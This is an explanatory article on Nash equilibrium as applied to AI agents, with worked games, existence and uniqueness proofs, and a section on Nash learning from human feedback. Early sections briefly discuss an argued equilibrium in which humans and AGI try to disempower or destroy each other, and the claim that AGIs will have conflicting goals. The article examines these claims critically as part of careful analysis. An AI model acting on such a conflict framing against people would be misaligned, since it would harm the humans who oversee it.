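# Nash Equilibrium in the Analysis of AI Agents: What Claims About Equilibria Require

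## Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player in a game, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash set out the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). Economists, political scientists and biologists have since used it to study situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose, such as when firms set prices, bidders compete at an auction, or states decide whether to arm.

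Writers on artificial intelligence often say that "X is the Nash equilibrium among advanced AI agents", where X may be attack, cooperation, mutual respect or the pursuit of resources. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people and able to carry out long plans) face a "single Nash equilibrium" in which each side tries to disempower or destroy the other. *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence*, an undated essay, concludes nearly the opposite, that sufficiently intelligent agents will treat others as they would like to be treated.

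These two claims do not yet contradict each other. Equilibrium is a property of strategies in a game, so a claim about equilibrium is neither true nor false until someone specifies the game. Mutual attack can be the only equilibrium between two agents under one set of payoffs and one of several under another. Salib and Goldstein specify a game. The Golden Rule essay gives reasons to think that cooperation is beneficial over time, but it does not specify strategies or payoffs, so a reader cannot check its claim about equilibrium.

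### The definitions

A game consists of a list of players, the strategies open to each, what each knows when choosing, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. In the simplest kind, each player chooses once, without knowing the others' choices. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a draft textbook chapter, points out that this single choice may still be a plan that covers a long stretch of time and any number of contingencies.

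A payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by a player's own goals, which may include the other player's welfare. As long as players choose single actions, only the order of the numbers matters, so payoffs of 1, 2 and 10 are equivalent to payoffs of 1, 2 and 3. It is less clear where an AI system's payoffs should come from. *AI Plays?* (2025), a paper on generalising Nash equilibrium, asks "What is the payoff function of AIs?" and leaves the question to future philosophical discussion. Anyone who claims an equilibrium among AI agents has to answer it, even if only by assuming an answer.

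A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against given strategies of the others. A dominant strategy is better than every alternative whatever the others do, so a player who has one can choose it without predicting their behaviour. A pure strategy is a single action played with certainty, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as tossing a coin to decide. Players who face or use mixed strategies maximise their expected payoff, so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order.

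For the formal definition, let s∗ stand for a combination of strategies, one per player, let s∗₋ᵢ stand for the strategies in it that belong to everyone except player i, and let uᵢ be player i's payoff. Then s∗ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ open to that player,

uᵢ(s∗) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s∗₋ᵢ).

The left side is player i's payoff when everyone plays s∗, and the right side is player i's payoff from switching to sᵢ while the others keep to s∗. The condition means that each strategy in s∗ is a best response to the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, express this as an announcement test: if all the players announced their strategies at the same time, none would want to reconsider.

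In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy must do at least as well as any alternative, so a player may be indifferent between several strategies. Mixed equilibria depend on this indifference. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) showed that a mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is optimal against the others' strategies. All the actions in the mix must therefore give the same expected payoff, which provides a practical method for finding the probabilities.

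### Three small games

In the tables below, each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

Writers on AI conflict turn most readily to the prisoner's dilemma. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) opens with the usual police version. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay quiet (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect).

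| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant for the row player and, since the game is symmetric, for the column player too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0.

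Allowing the players to randomise does not add another equilibrium. Suppose the column player cooperates with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting yields 1 + q more, which is positive for any q. No best response gives cooperation positive probability, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, takes its second name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or desert to catch a hare alone. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, uses it with these payoffs:

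| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best response depends on what the other player does. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. The other two outcomes are not, because in each of them either player would gain by switching alone.

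There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the column player cooperates with probability q, the row player expects 3q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from defecting. These are equal when q = 1/2. If both players cooperate with probability 1/2, each is therefore indifferent between the two actions and can't gain by changing strategy, and each expects a payoff of 1.5. A player who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate should cooperate, and one who thinks it less likely should defect. This threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If mutual cooperation had a payoff of 10 instead of 3, the ranking of outcomes and the pure equilibria would stay the same, but the threshold would fall to 1/9.

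The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether a player would rather exploit a cooperator or cooperate with it. Osborne illustrates this with two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. If each would most like to be the only one armed, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If weapons cost so much that each would rather refrain when the other refrains, they are in an assurance game, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Describing AI developers or AI systems as being in an "arms race" therefore doesn't establish whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because the phrase doesn't specify which of these preferences they have.

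In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, the losing player would win by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. To find a mixed equilibrium, suppose the column player shows heads with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q were above 1/2, the row player would always show heads, the column player would then do best to always show tails, and q would be 0, a contradiction. A value below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. So q must be 1/2, and by the same reasoning the row player must also show heads with probability 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is 0. This is the game's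 only equilibrium, and it predicts how often each player shows heads over many plays, not what a player will show on a given occasion.

### What the definition leaves out

An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both players get 1 when they could each have had 3. The definition allows this because it compares a player's payoff only with what that player could get by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium may therefore not survive if players can change strategies together. Two prisoners who could do so would each gain 2. Nash deliberately excluded joint changes by assuming that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

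That assumption may fit AI agents badly. Clifton expects AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments and model one another. Modellers can add these abilities to the game as extra strategies or knowledge and solve it again. The result is still a Nash equilibrium, but of a different game. Holt and Roth describe this approach as a general trend in game theory, in which modellers include the means of enforcing an agreement in the game itself.

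A game can also have more than one Nash equilibrium. Nash remarked in 1950 that, outside two-player zero-sum games, different equilibria may give the players different payoffs. In the assurance game, the three equilibria give each player 3, 1.5 and 1. Referring to "the Nash equilibrium" of a game therefore adds the claim that there is only one. Where there are several, a prediction needs an equilibrium selection argument, a reason why players would arrive at one and not another.

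Finally, people do not always play equilibria, even unique ones. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) give the traveler's dilemma as an example in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. Two people each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the person who named more pays the other $5. At any equal pair above 180, a player can gain $4 by naming one dollar less, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180. Of some 21,000 students of game theory who answered the question online, 22% chose 180 and 43% chose 300. The best response to the whole set of answers was 298, so students who correctly worked out the equilibrium and chose 180 did worse than those who guessed well what others would choose.

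According to Holt and Roth, the prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that equilibrium might predict behaviour poorly. In that experiment and many later ones, players often managed some cooperation. In other games, play settles on the equilibrium quickly once players have some experience.

A failed prediction does not always count against the theory. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that the students may have cared about more than dollars. Someone who dislikes taking a few dollars from a well-meaning partner may prefer that both name 300, and between two such people (300, 300) is an equilibrium. It is hard to tell from the choices alone whether the players failed to play the equilibrium or the modeller wrote down the wrong payoffs.

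### Equilibria in actions and equilibria in goals

Osborne and Rubinstein similarly remark that guilt at defecting on a cooperator could make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. With the numbers above, if guilt reduces the payoff for exploiting a cooperator by 3, from 5 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the assurance game. The set of equilibria changes because the players' goals have changed, even though the players are no more intelligent or better informed than before.

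Game theory ordinarily takes goals as given. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) write in *Introduction to Game Theory* that players pursue "well-defined exogenous objectives", meaning objectives fixed outside the model. The result is an equilibrium in actions, in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what the players want. Salib and Goldstein's claim concerns an equilibrium of this kind. They argue from how developers train AI systems, and how training has gone wrong, that AGIs will probably have goals that conflict with human ones. Their game then takes that conflict as a premise. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) also concerns actions. One of its theorems is about who buys from whom among two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans, with the ranking of the sellers' usefulness fixed in advance.

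Other claims are about the goals themselves. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether, in the long run after AGI, good values are at an inherent disadvantage against rivals such as "locust-like" value systems. The Golden Rule essay says that agents who see that cooperation maximises their long-term benefits learn ethical principles "and thus adopt human values". This conclusion about goals does not follow from a claim about actions, because an agent that cooperates for its own benefit still has the goals it started with, and has no reason to go on cooperating once that no longer benefits it.

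An equilibrium in goals requires a game in which somebody chooses goals or some process selects them. Suppose two firms each deploy an agent in the prisoner's dilemma above, and each firm wants as many points as possible. Each firm picks its agent's objective, the quantity the agent will maximise, which can be plain (points only) or restrained (points, less 3 for exploiting a cooperator). If the agents can see each other's objectives, two restrained agents are in the assurance game and may settle on cooperation, for 3 points each. If one firm then switched to a plain objective, the other firm's agent would expect defection and defect too, leaving the firm that switched with 1 point. Restrained objectives can therefore be an equilibrium. If the agents cannot see each other's objectives, a firm that switches gets 5 points because the other agent still cooperates, so this equilibrium no longer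 exists. Plain objectives on both sides are an equilibrium in either case.

An equilibrium can arise through selection instead of choice. Holt and Roth describe how biologists treat a payoff as a change in fitness and a mixed strategy as the proportions of a population that behave in different ways, without assuming that anyone is rational. Anyone who makes this kind of claim about AI has to explain what copies the agents' goals and why agents with certain goals leave more copies.

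### Five questions for any claim

1. What is the game? The claim should name the players, their strategies, what they know and their payoffs, and it should be clear whether the strategies are actions or goals.

2. Which solution concept does the claim use? A solution concept is a rule that picks out certain combinations of strategies as the solutions of a game. Nash equilibrium is one such rule. Dominance demands more of a game, and correlated equilibrium, which lets players randomise jointly, allows more outcomes. Reinhard Selten and others developed stricter versions that discard some Nash equilibria as bad advice to perfectly rational players.

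3. Does an equilibrium exist? Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may use mixed strategies. Outside those conditions the claim needs its own proof.

4. Is the equilibrium unique, and if not, what selects it? A proof that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium leaves open whether mutual defection is one too.

5. Why would these agents play it? Osborne separates two requirements: each player chooses the best action given a belief about the others, and that belief is correct. The usual assumption in game theory, according to the encyclopedia entry *Game Theory*, is that the structure of the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In the assurance game even that does not tell a player which equilibrium to expect. Experience of past play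 is another possible source of correct beliefs, and *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) presents a proof that reasoning language models come to play in a Nash-like way when a game repeats. Clifton doubts the other requirement, and warns that a complex network of decision-making heuristics may govern some AI systems, one that a payoff function does not easily capture.

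## When an equilibrium exists and when it is unique

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and actions, has an equilibrium. Anyone who models AI agents with such a game therefore doesn't have to prove that an equilibrium exists, only that it is unique. In games with infinitely many actions, an equilibrium may not exist. Nash's proof shows which features of a game the guarantee depends on.

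### Nash's proof for finite games

The proof treats an equilibrium as a fixed point of a rule, meaning an input that is among the outputs the rule returns for it. In 1950 Nash considered a rule that takes a combination of mixed strategies, s, and returns the set B(s) of all combinations in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others do in s. If s belongs to B(s), each strategy in s is a best response to the rest, so s is an equilibrium.

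The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that a rule of this kind has a fixed point under certain conditions. The set of inputs must be compact and convex, B(s) must be non-empty and convex for every s, and the rule must have a closed graph. Nash's proof consists of checking that finite games meet these conditions.

A mixed strategy for a player with m actions is a list of m probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all combinations of such lists, one for each player, is convex, which means a weighted average of any two members is also a member. The set is also compact, which for lists of numbers means the numbers stay within fixed bounds and a sequence of members cannot converge to something outside the set. With two players and two actions each, the set can be drawn as a square, with each player's probability of choosing their first action along one axis.

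B(s) is never empty, because each player has finitely many actions and at least one gives the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies. It is convex because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. If two strategies give the highest available payoff, say 4, any mixture of them also gives 4.

The graph of B is closed if t belongs to B(s) whenever a sequence of combinations s₁, s₂, … converges to s, a sequence t₁, t₂, … converges to t, and each tₙ belongs to B(sₙ). Given such sequences, each player's strategy in tₙ does at least as well against the others' strategies in sₙ as any alternative does. Expected payoffs are continuous in the probabilities, so the same is true of t and s in the limit. Therefore t belongs to B(s), Kakutani's theorem applies, and the game has an equilibrium.

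Matching pennies shows why B(s) has to be convex. As the column player's probability of heads rises past 1/2, the row player's best response switches from always tails to always heads. At exactly 1/2, every mixture of the two is a best response, and the equilibrium uses one of these mixtures. If players could use only pure strategies, the best response would jump directly from tails to heads and there would be no fixed point.

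In 1951 Nash published a simpler proof that uses an older theorem, due to L. E. J. Brouwer, about rules that return a single output. For each action a of player i, let the gain be the amount by which switching to a would improve on the player's current expected payoff, or zero if it would not improve on it. The rule then adjusts each probability:

new probability of a = (old probability of a + gain from a) / (1 + sum of player i's gains).

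In the assurance game above, suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.6. Cooperating gives 1.8, defecting gives 1.6, and the current mixture gives 1.72. The gain from cooperating is 0.08, so the new probability of cooperating is 0.68/1.08, or about 0.63. At an equilibrium all gains are zero and nothing changes. Conversely, every player uses at least one action that does no better than the player's current mixture, so its gain is zero. If any other action had a positive gain, the division would reduce the zero-gain action's probability. A fixed point must therefore have no gains, which makes it an equilibrium. The rule is a device for the proof and does not imply that players would adjust their behaviour this way.

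The 1951 paper also proves that if a game treats its players identically, it has an equilibrium in which they all use the same mixed strategy. This matters for copies of a single AI system, which cannot take different roles unless something in the situation distinguishes them.

### Games without an equilibrium

Suppose two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and both get 0 if they tie. This game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Whatever mixed strategy one player uses, there is some number N that they exceed less than 1% of the time. By naming N + 1, the other player wins more than 99% of the time and expects a payoff above 0.98. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore need to expect at least 0.98, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to zero.

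The proof fails here because the set of strategies has no upper bound and so is not compact. With a cap of 100, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players name 100. A model of an arms race in which each side always gains from being slightly ahead has the same problem unless the modeller includes a budget or a cost. The equilibrium then depends on the budget or cost the modeller chose.

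A game can have an equilibrium even when players have infinitely many actions. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that a game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's set of actions is compact and the payoffs are continuous. For instance, a player might choose any share of a fixed budget, from 0 to 1. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over a continuum, which a finite list of numbers cannot in general describe, so Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces and then followed the remaining steps of Nash's proof.

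Without continuous payoffs, an agent may have no best response. Suppose a single agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and receives x, except that it receives 0 for choosing exactly 1. For any choice below 1, a number slightly closer to 1 is better, so no choice is best. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) lists economic situations where payoffs jump: a firm loses its customers when its price rises just above a rival's, a bidder's payoff jumps when the bid becomes high enough to win, and a politician's payoff jumps at the winning number of votes. AI agents that set prices or bid in auctions would face the same jumps.

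Some games have no equilibrium even when players can randomise. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, study a zero-sum game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957. One player chooses x and the other chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The first player wins 1 if y is below x or more than 1/2 above it, loses 1 if y is above x by less than 1/2, and gets 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2. By choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, the first player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3, and no strategy guarantees more. By choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the second player can hold that payoff to at most 3/7, and no strategy holds it lower. A zero-sum game has an equilibrium only if these two limits are equal, so this game has none. Aspect and Ewerhart note that the game also describes a contest in which two sides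 divide their forces between two battlefields and one side has a head start.

If AI agents are treated as having finitely many actions because they run on digital computers, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but a prediction based on it can depend on modelling details that seem not to matter. Aspect and Ewerhart showed this by restricting both players to a grid of evenly spaced numbers. However fine the grid is, the first player's equilibrium payoff is 2/5 if the number of steps is even (at least four) and 3/7 if it is odd (at least five). A grid with an odd number of steps contains no two numbers exactly 1/2 apart, and if the modeller adjusts the payoffs to restore ties of that kind, the first player's equilibrium payoff becomes 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2, depending on the adjustment.

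In many practical cases, a better remedy is to use Reny's conditions under which a game with jumps in its payoffs still has an equilibrium. One is that whenever one player's payoff jumps down, another player's jumps up, as happens when customers move between firms. Another is that each player can secure nearly their current payoff even if the others deviate slightly. When two firms compete on price, a firm that makes a profit can do this by cutting its price a little. If the strategy sets are also compact and convex, and each player's payoff is single-peaked in their own strategy, these two conditions ensure an equilibrium in pure strategies.

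In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) change what counts as a mixed strategy. Under the usual definition, the probability of an infinite collection of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finite collections. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, including the game of naming the larger number. The new strategies include one in which a player names some whole number, although each particular number has probability zero. No physical or computational procedure for picking a number could behave like this, because the probabilities of all its possible outputs would add up to zero. Aspect and Ewerhart also explain that if both players use such strategies, the expected payoff can depend on whose choice one averages over first. Khan and colleagues therefore single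 out equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game, for which they argue the order does not matter. Their theorem is useful for studying infinite games, but an AI agent could not exactly carry out an equilibrium in these strategies.

### Ways to prove that there is only one

The simplest way to show that an equilibrium is unique is to delete strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if the player has another that does better whatever the other players do. Nash observed that no equilibrium can include such a strategy, so deleting it never removes an equilibrium. Deleting one player's strategies may make some of another player's strategies dominated, and the analyst can then delete those too. If only one combination of strategies is left at the end, it is the only equilibrium.

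In the following game the row player has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the column player has those of the assurance game.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The column player has no dominant strategy and prefers to cooperate if the row player cooperates. But defection is dominant for the row player, so we can delete the top row. In the remaining row, the column player gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though only one of the players wants to exploit the other. To reach this conclusion, the column player has to know the row player's payoffs and expect the row player to act on them. Longer chains of deletion require more of this knowledge, such as knowing what the other player knows.

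The deleted strategy must be strictly worse. In one of Nash's examples, both players receive 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. The second action is never better than the first and sometimes worse, but both players choosing it is still an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone. Deleting actions that are only weakly dominated can therefore make an equilibrium look unique when it isn't.

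Two-player zero-sum games offer a different kind of uniqueness. Let u be the row player's payoff, which the column player tries to make as small as possible, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

The inequalities hold because x is a best response to y, y′ to x′, x′ to y′, and y to x. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, all the terms are equal. So every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and the players can choose their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, as in (x, y′) and (x′, y).

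The common payoff is the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the largest expected payoff the row player can guarantee equals the smallest to which the column player can hold the row player:

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y).

This gives each player a reason to play an equilibrium strategy without having to predict the opponent. The row player, for example, gets at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does. An assurance game has no such guarantee. A player who cooperates because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium gets 0 if the other player defects because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

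The value is unique, but the equilibrium strategies may not be. If the row player in matching pennies could show heads with either hand, the equilibrium would still require heads half the time, but those plays could be split between the hands in any way. The result also depends on having only two players. We can add a third player to the assurance game who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The three payoffs then always add up to zero, but the game still has three equilibria with different payoffs. So describing three AI developers as being in a zero-sum race does not imply that their game has a single value.

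A further route applies when players choose quantities. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games in which each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, meaning roughly that each additional unit brings no more benefit than the one before. Such games have an equilibrium in pure strategies, provided that the set of possible strategies is compact and convex and the payoffs are continuous. For uniqueness, Rosen used a stronger condition called diagonal strict concavity. Let ∇ᵢuᵢ(x) be the marginal payoff of player i at the combination x, that is, the rate at which the payoff changes as i's own strategy changes. The condition is that there are positive weights rᵢ such that, for any two different combinations x and x′,

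Σᵢ rᵢ [∇ᵢuᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(x′)] · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) > 0.

This rules out a second equilibrium because, if x and x′ were two different equilibria, they would violate Rosen's condition. At x, no player can gain by moving towards x′, so ∇ᵢuᵢ(x) · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0 for every player i. Likewise, no player can gain at x′ by moving towards x, so ∇ᵢuᵢ(x′) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ 0. Adding these terms with the weights rᵢ gives the left side of Rosen's condition, which would then be at most zero, but the condition requires it to be positive.

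Suppose, for example, that two firms decide how many AI agents to deploy in a market, x for one firm and y for the other, each between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are x(1 − x − ky) and y(1 − y − kx), where k measures how much each firm's agents reduce the other's earnings. For any k, each firm's payoff is strictly concave in its own choice. If two combinations of choices differ by d in x and e in y, Rosen's sum with equal weights is 2d² + 2e² + 2kde, which is positive for every two distinct combinations only if k is below 2. With k = 1, the only equilibrium is for each firm to deploy 1/3.

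With k = 3 there are three equilibria. In one, each firm deploys 1/5. In the other two, one firm deploys 1/2 and the other deploys nothing. Diminishing returns for each firm therefore don't guarantee a unique equilibrium. Each firm's effect on the other must also be weak enough relative to those diminishing returns.

Lecture notes by Sakos (2025) in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* use a stronger form of the condition, called strong monotonicity, in which the sum must exceed a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between x and x′. The example meets this stronger condition whenever k is below 2. Rosen also modelled players who, when out of equilibrium, keep adjusting their strategies in the direction that raises their own payoffs. For k below 2, this process leads the two firms to the equilibrium from any starting point, which suggests how they might come to play it.

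Rosen's condition never holds for mixed strategies in an ordinary finite game. Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so if only one player's strategy changes, that player's marginal payoffs stay the same and the sum in Rosen's condition is zero, which violates the strict inequality it requires. Proving uniqueness then requires a different argument, or the modeller has to add a term that makes payoffs strictly concave in each player's own probabilities.

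### Why the number of equilibria is usually odd

The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies each have one equilibrium, and the assurance game has three. The economist Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria. "Almost all" means that if someone drew the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero.

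The reason is easiest to see in a method that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 for finding equilibria of two-player games. The method follows a path of strategy combinations along which all but one of the conditions for equilibrium hold. Each path that does not close into a loop has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One of these ends is an artificial starting point, at which no player has chosen anything, and the rest are equilibria, so the number of equilibria is odd. Wilson extended this kind of argument to games with more players.

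Exceptions involve exact ties. In a game from Nash, each player gets 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise, and there are exactly two equilibria. If each player gets 0.01 when both choose their second action, a third equilibrium appears, in mixed strategies. If each loses 0.01 in that case, only one equilibrium remains. An analyst who finds exactly two equilibria in a model of AI agents has either missed one or built a model in which a tiny change in payoffs would change the number of equilibria.

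Wilson's theorem does not limit how many equilibria a game can have. If two players each choose one of ten actions and each get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, the game has 1,023 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of actions that both players could randomise over evenly. Repeated games often have infinitely many equilibria.

### A unique equilibrium between language-model policies

In one use of game theory in AI, training language models to give responses that people prefer, there is a proof that the equilibrium is unique. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a score to these comparisons, and training raises the model's expected score. A single score ranks the responses, so if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can agree with all three comparisons.

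A game does not need scores. In 2024 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training a model towards the equilibrium of a game between two policies, a method they called Nash learning from human feedback. A policy is the probability distribution from which a model draws its response to each prompt, so it is already a mixed strategy over responses. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey this and related methods. In the version they set out, the first player chooses a policy π to maximise the following payoff, and the second chooses a policy σ to minimise it:

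J(π, σ) = W(π, σ) − τ KL(π‖ρ) + τ KL(σ‖ρ).

W(π, σ) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to a response from σ. The reference policy ρ is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a policy differs from the reference. For a given prompt, KL(π‖ρ) is the sum, over all responses, of π(response) × log[π(response)/ρ(response)]. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The number τ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep training from damaging abilities the model already has.

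Cai and colleagues credit the proof that this game has a unique equilibrium to Chenlu Ye and colleagues (2024). The proof combines the two-player zero-sum result with the curvature that the penalty adds. If two different policies were both best responses to the same opponent on one prompt, their average would have a win rate halfway between theirs, but its penalty would be smaller than the average of their penalties because the divergence is strictly convex. The average would then do better against that opponent than either policy, so neither could have been a best response. Each opponent therefore has exactly one best response.

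Suppose that (π, σ) and (π′, σ′) are both equilibria. Because one player's gain is the other's loss in this game, (π′, σ) is also an equilibrium. Then π and π′ are both best responses to σ, so they must be the same policy. By the same argument, σ and σ′ are the same, so there is only one equilibrium. Since the game is symmetric, swapping the players' policies in this equilibrium also gives an equilibrium, which must be the same one, so both players use the same policy. Existence follows from Nash's argument, because a payoff that is concave in a player's own strategy still makes the set of best responses convex.

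Without the penalty, this proof fails at the first step. The win rate alone is linear in a player's probabilities, so a player may have many best responses. For example, if people were indifferent between two responses in every comparison, any division of probability between them would do equally well. The penalty makes the division closest to the reference policy the best one.

The averaging step also works only if the average of two permitted policies is itself permitted. This is true if a policy can be any distribution over responses, but a particular neural network may not be able to represent every such average. Even if the equilibrium policy is unique, many settings of a network's weights may produce it. The proof therefore establishes uniqueness for an idealised policy and not for the trained model.

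### A cycle of preferences

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The table gives the win rate of each row's response against each column's, counting a response as winning half the time against itself.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| **B** | 10% | 50% | 70% |
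| **C** | 60% | 30% | 50% |

A cycle can arise even if each person has a consistent ranking. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. But consistent rankings can't fully explain the cycle in the table. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so if everyone had one, the three percentages would add up to at most 200. They add up to 220, so at least a fifth of the people must have circular preferences themselves, perhaps because different features stand out in different comparisons.

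Without the penalty, this is a constant-sum game with win rates as payoffs. Suppose the opponent uses the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. In an equilibrium where all three are in use, each must have the same win rate against this mixture, and by symmetry that rate is one half. For response A the condition is 0.5a + 0.9b + 0.4c = 0.5. Since a + b + c = 1, one can subtract 0.5(a + b + c) from the left and 0.5 from the right, which leaves 0.4b = 0.1c. The same steps for B and C give 0.2c = 0.4a and 0.1a = 0.2b. Hence a = 2b and c = 4b, and the equilibrium is

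A with probability 2/7, B with probability 1/7, C with probability 4/7.

There is no other equilibrium. A policy that uses only B and C is not optimal against itself, because B does better than C against any mixture of the two. Always using B is not optimal against itself either, because A beats B. Policies that leave out B or C fail in the same way. The game without the penalty can therefore also have a unique equilibrium, but this depends on the preferences. With the penalty, the equilibrium is unique for any preferences.

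The equilibrium gives the most weight to C, although C loses to B 70% of the time and only narrowly beats A. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other, so C is common because A beats B so heavily. If people preferred A to B only 60% of the time, the equilibrium would become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. C's share would fall from 57% to 25%, even though people's preferences between C and the other two responses had not changed.

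Cai and colleagues contrast these games with methods that train a policy against a fixed opponent. If the opponent chose A, B and C equally often, A would win 60% of the time, B about 43% and C about 47%. Without a penalty, training would produce a policy that always gives A, which loses 60% of the time to one that always gives C. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

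The penalty weakens this guarantee. If the reference policy uses all three responses equally and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is about 43% A, 15% B and 42% C. A policy that always gave A would be preferred to this one about 52% of the time, and only its distance from the reference policy stops it from being a better response in the penalised game. As τ grows, the equilibrium approaches the reference policy. The penalty therefore makes the equilibrium unique, but which equilibrium results depends on the developer's choice of penalty size and reference policy.

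Cai and colleagues interpret the equilibrium as the aligned policy. On this view, a policy is aligned if no competing policy can do better against it than it does against itself, rather than if it maximises some hidden measure of human satisfaction. This definition makes sense even when preferences are cyclic. Developers can also measure how close a policy is to the target by its duality gap, which is the highest payoff a rival could get against it minus the lowest payoff it could get against a rival. For a policy that always gives A in the unpenalised cycle, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and at an equilibrium the gap is zero.

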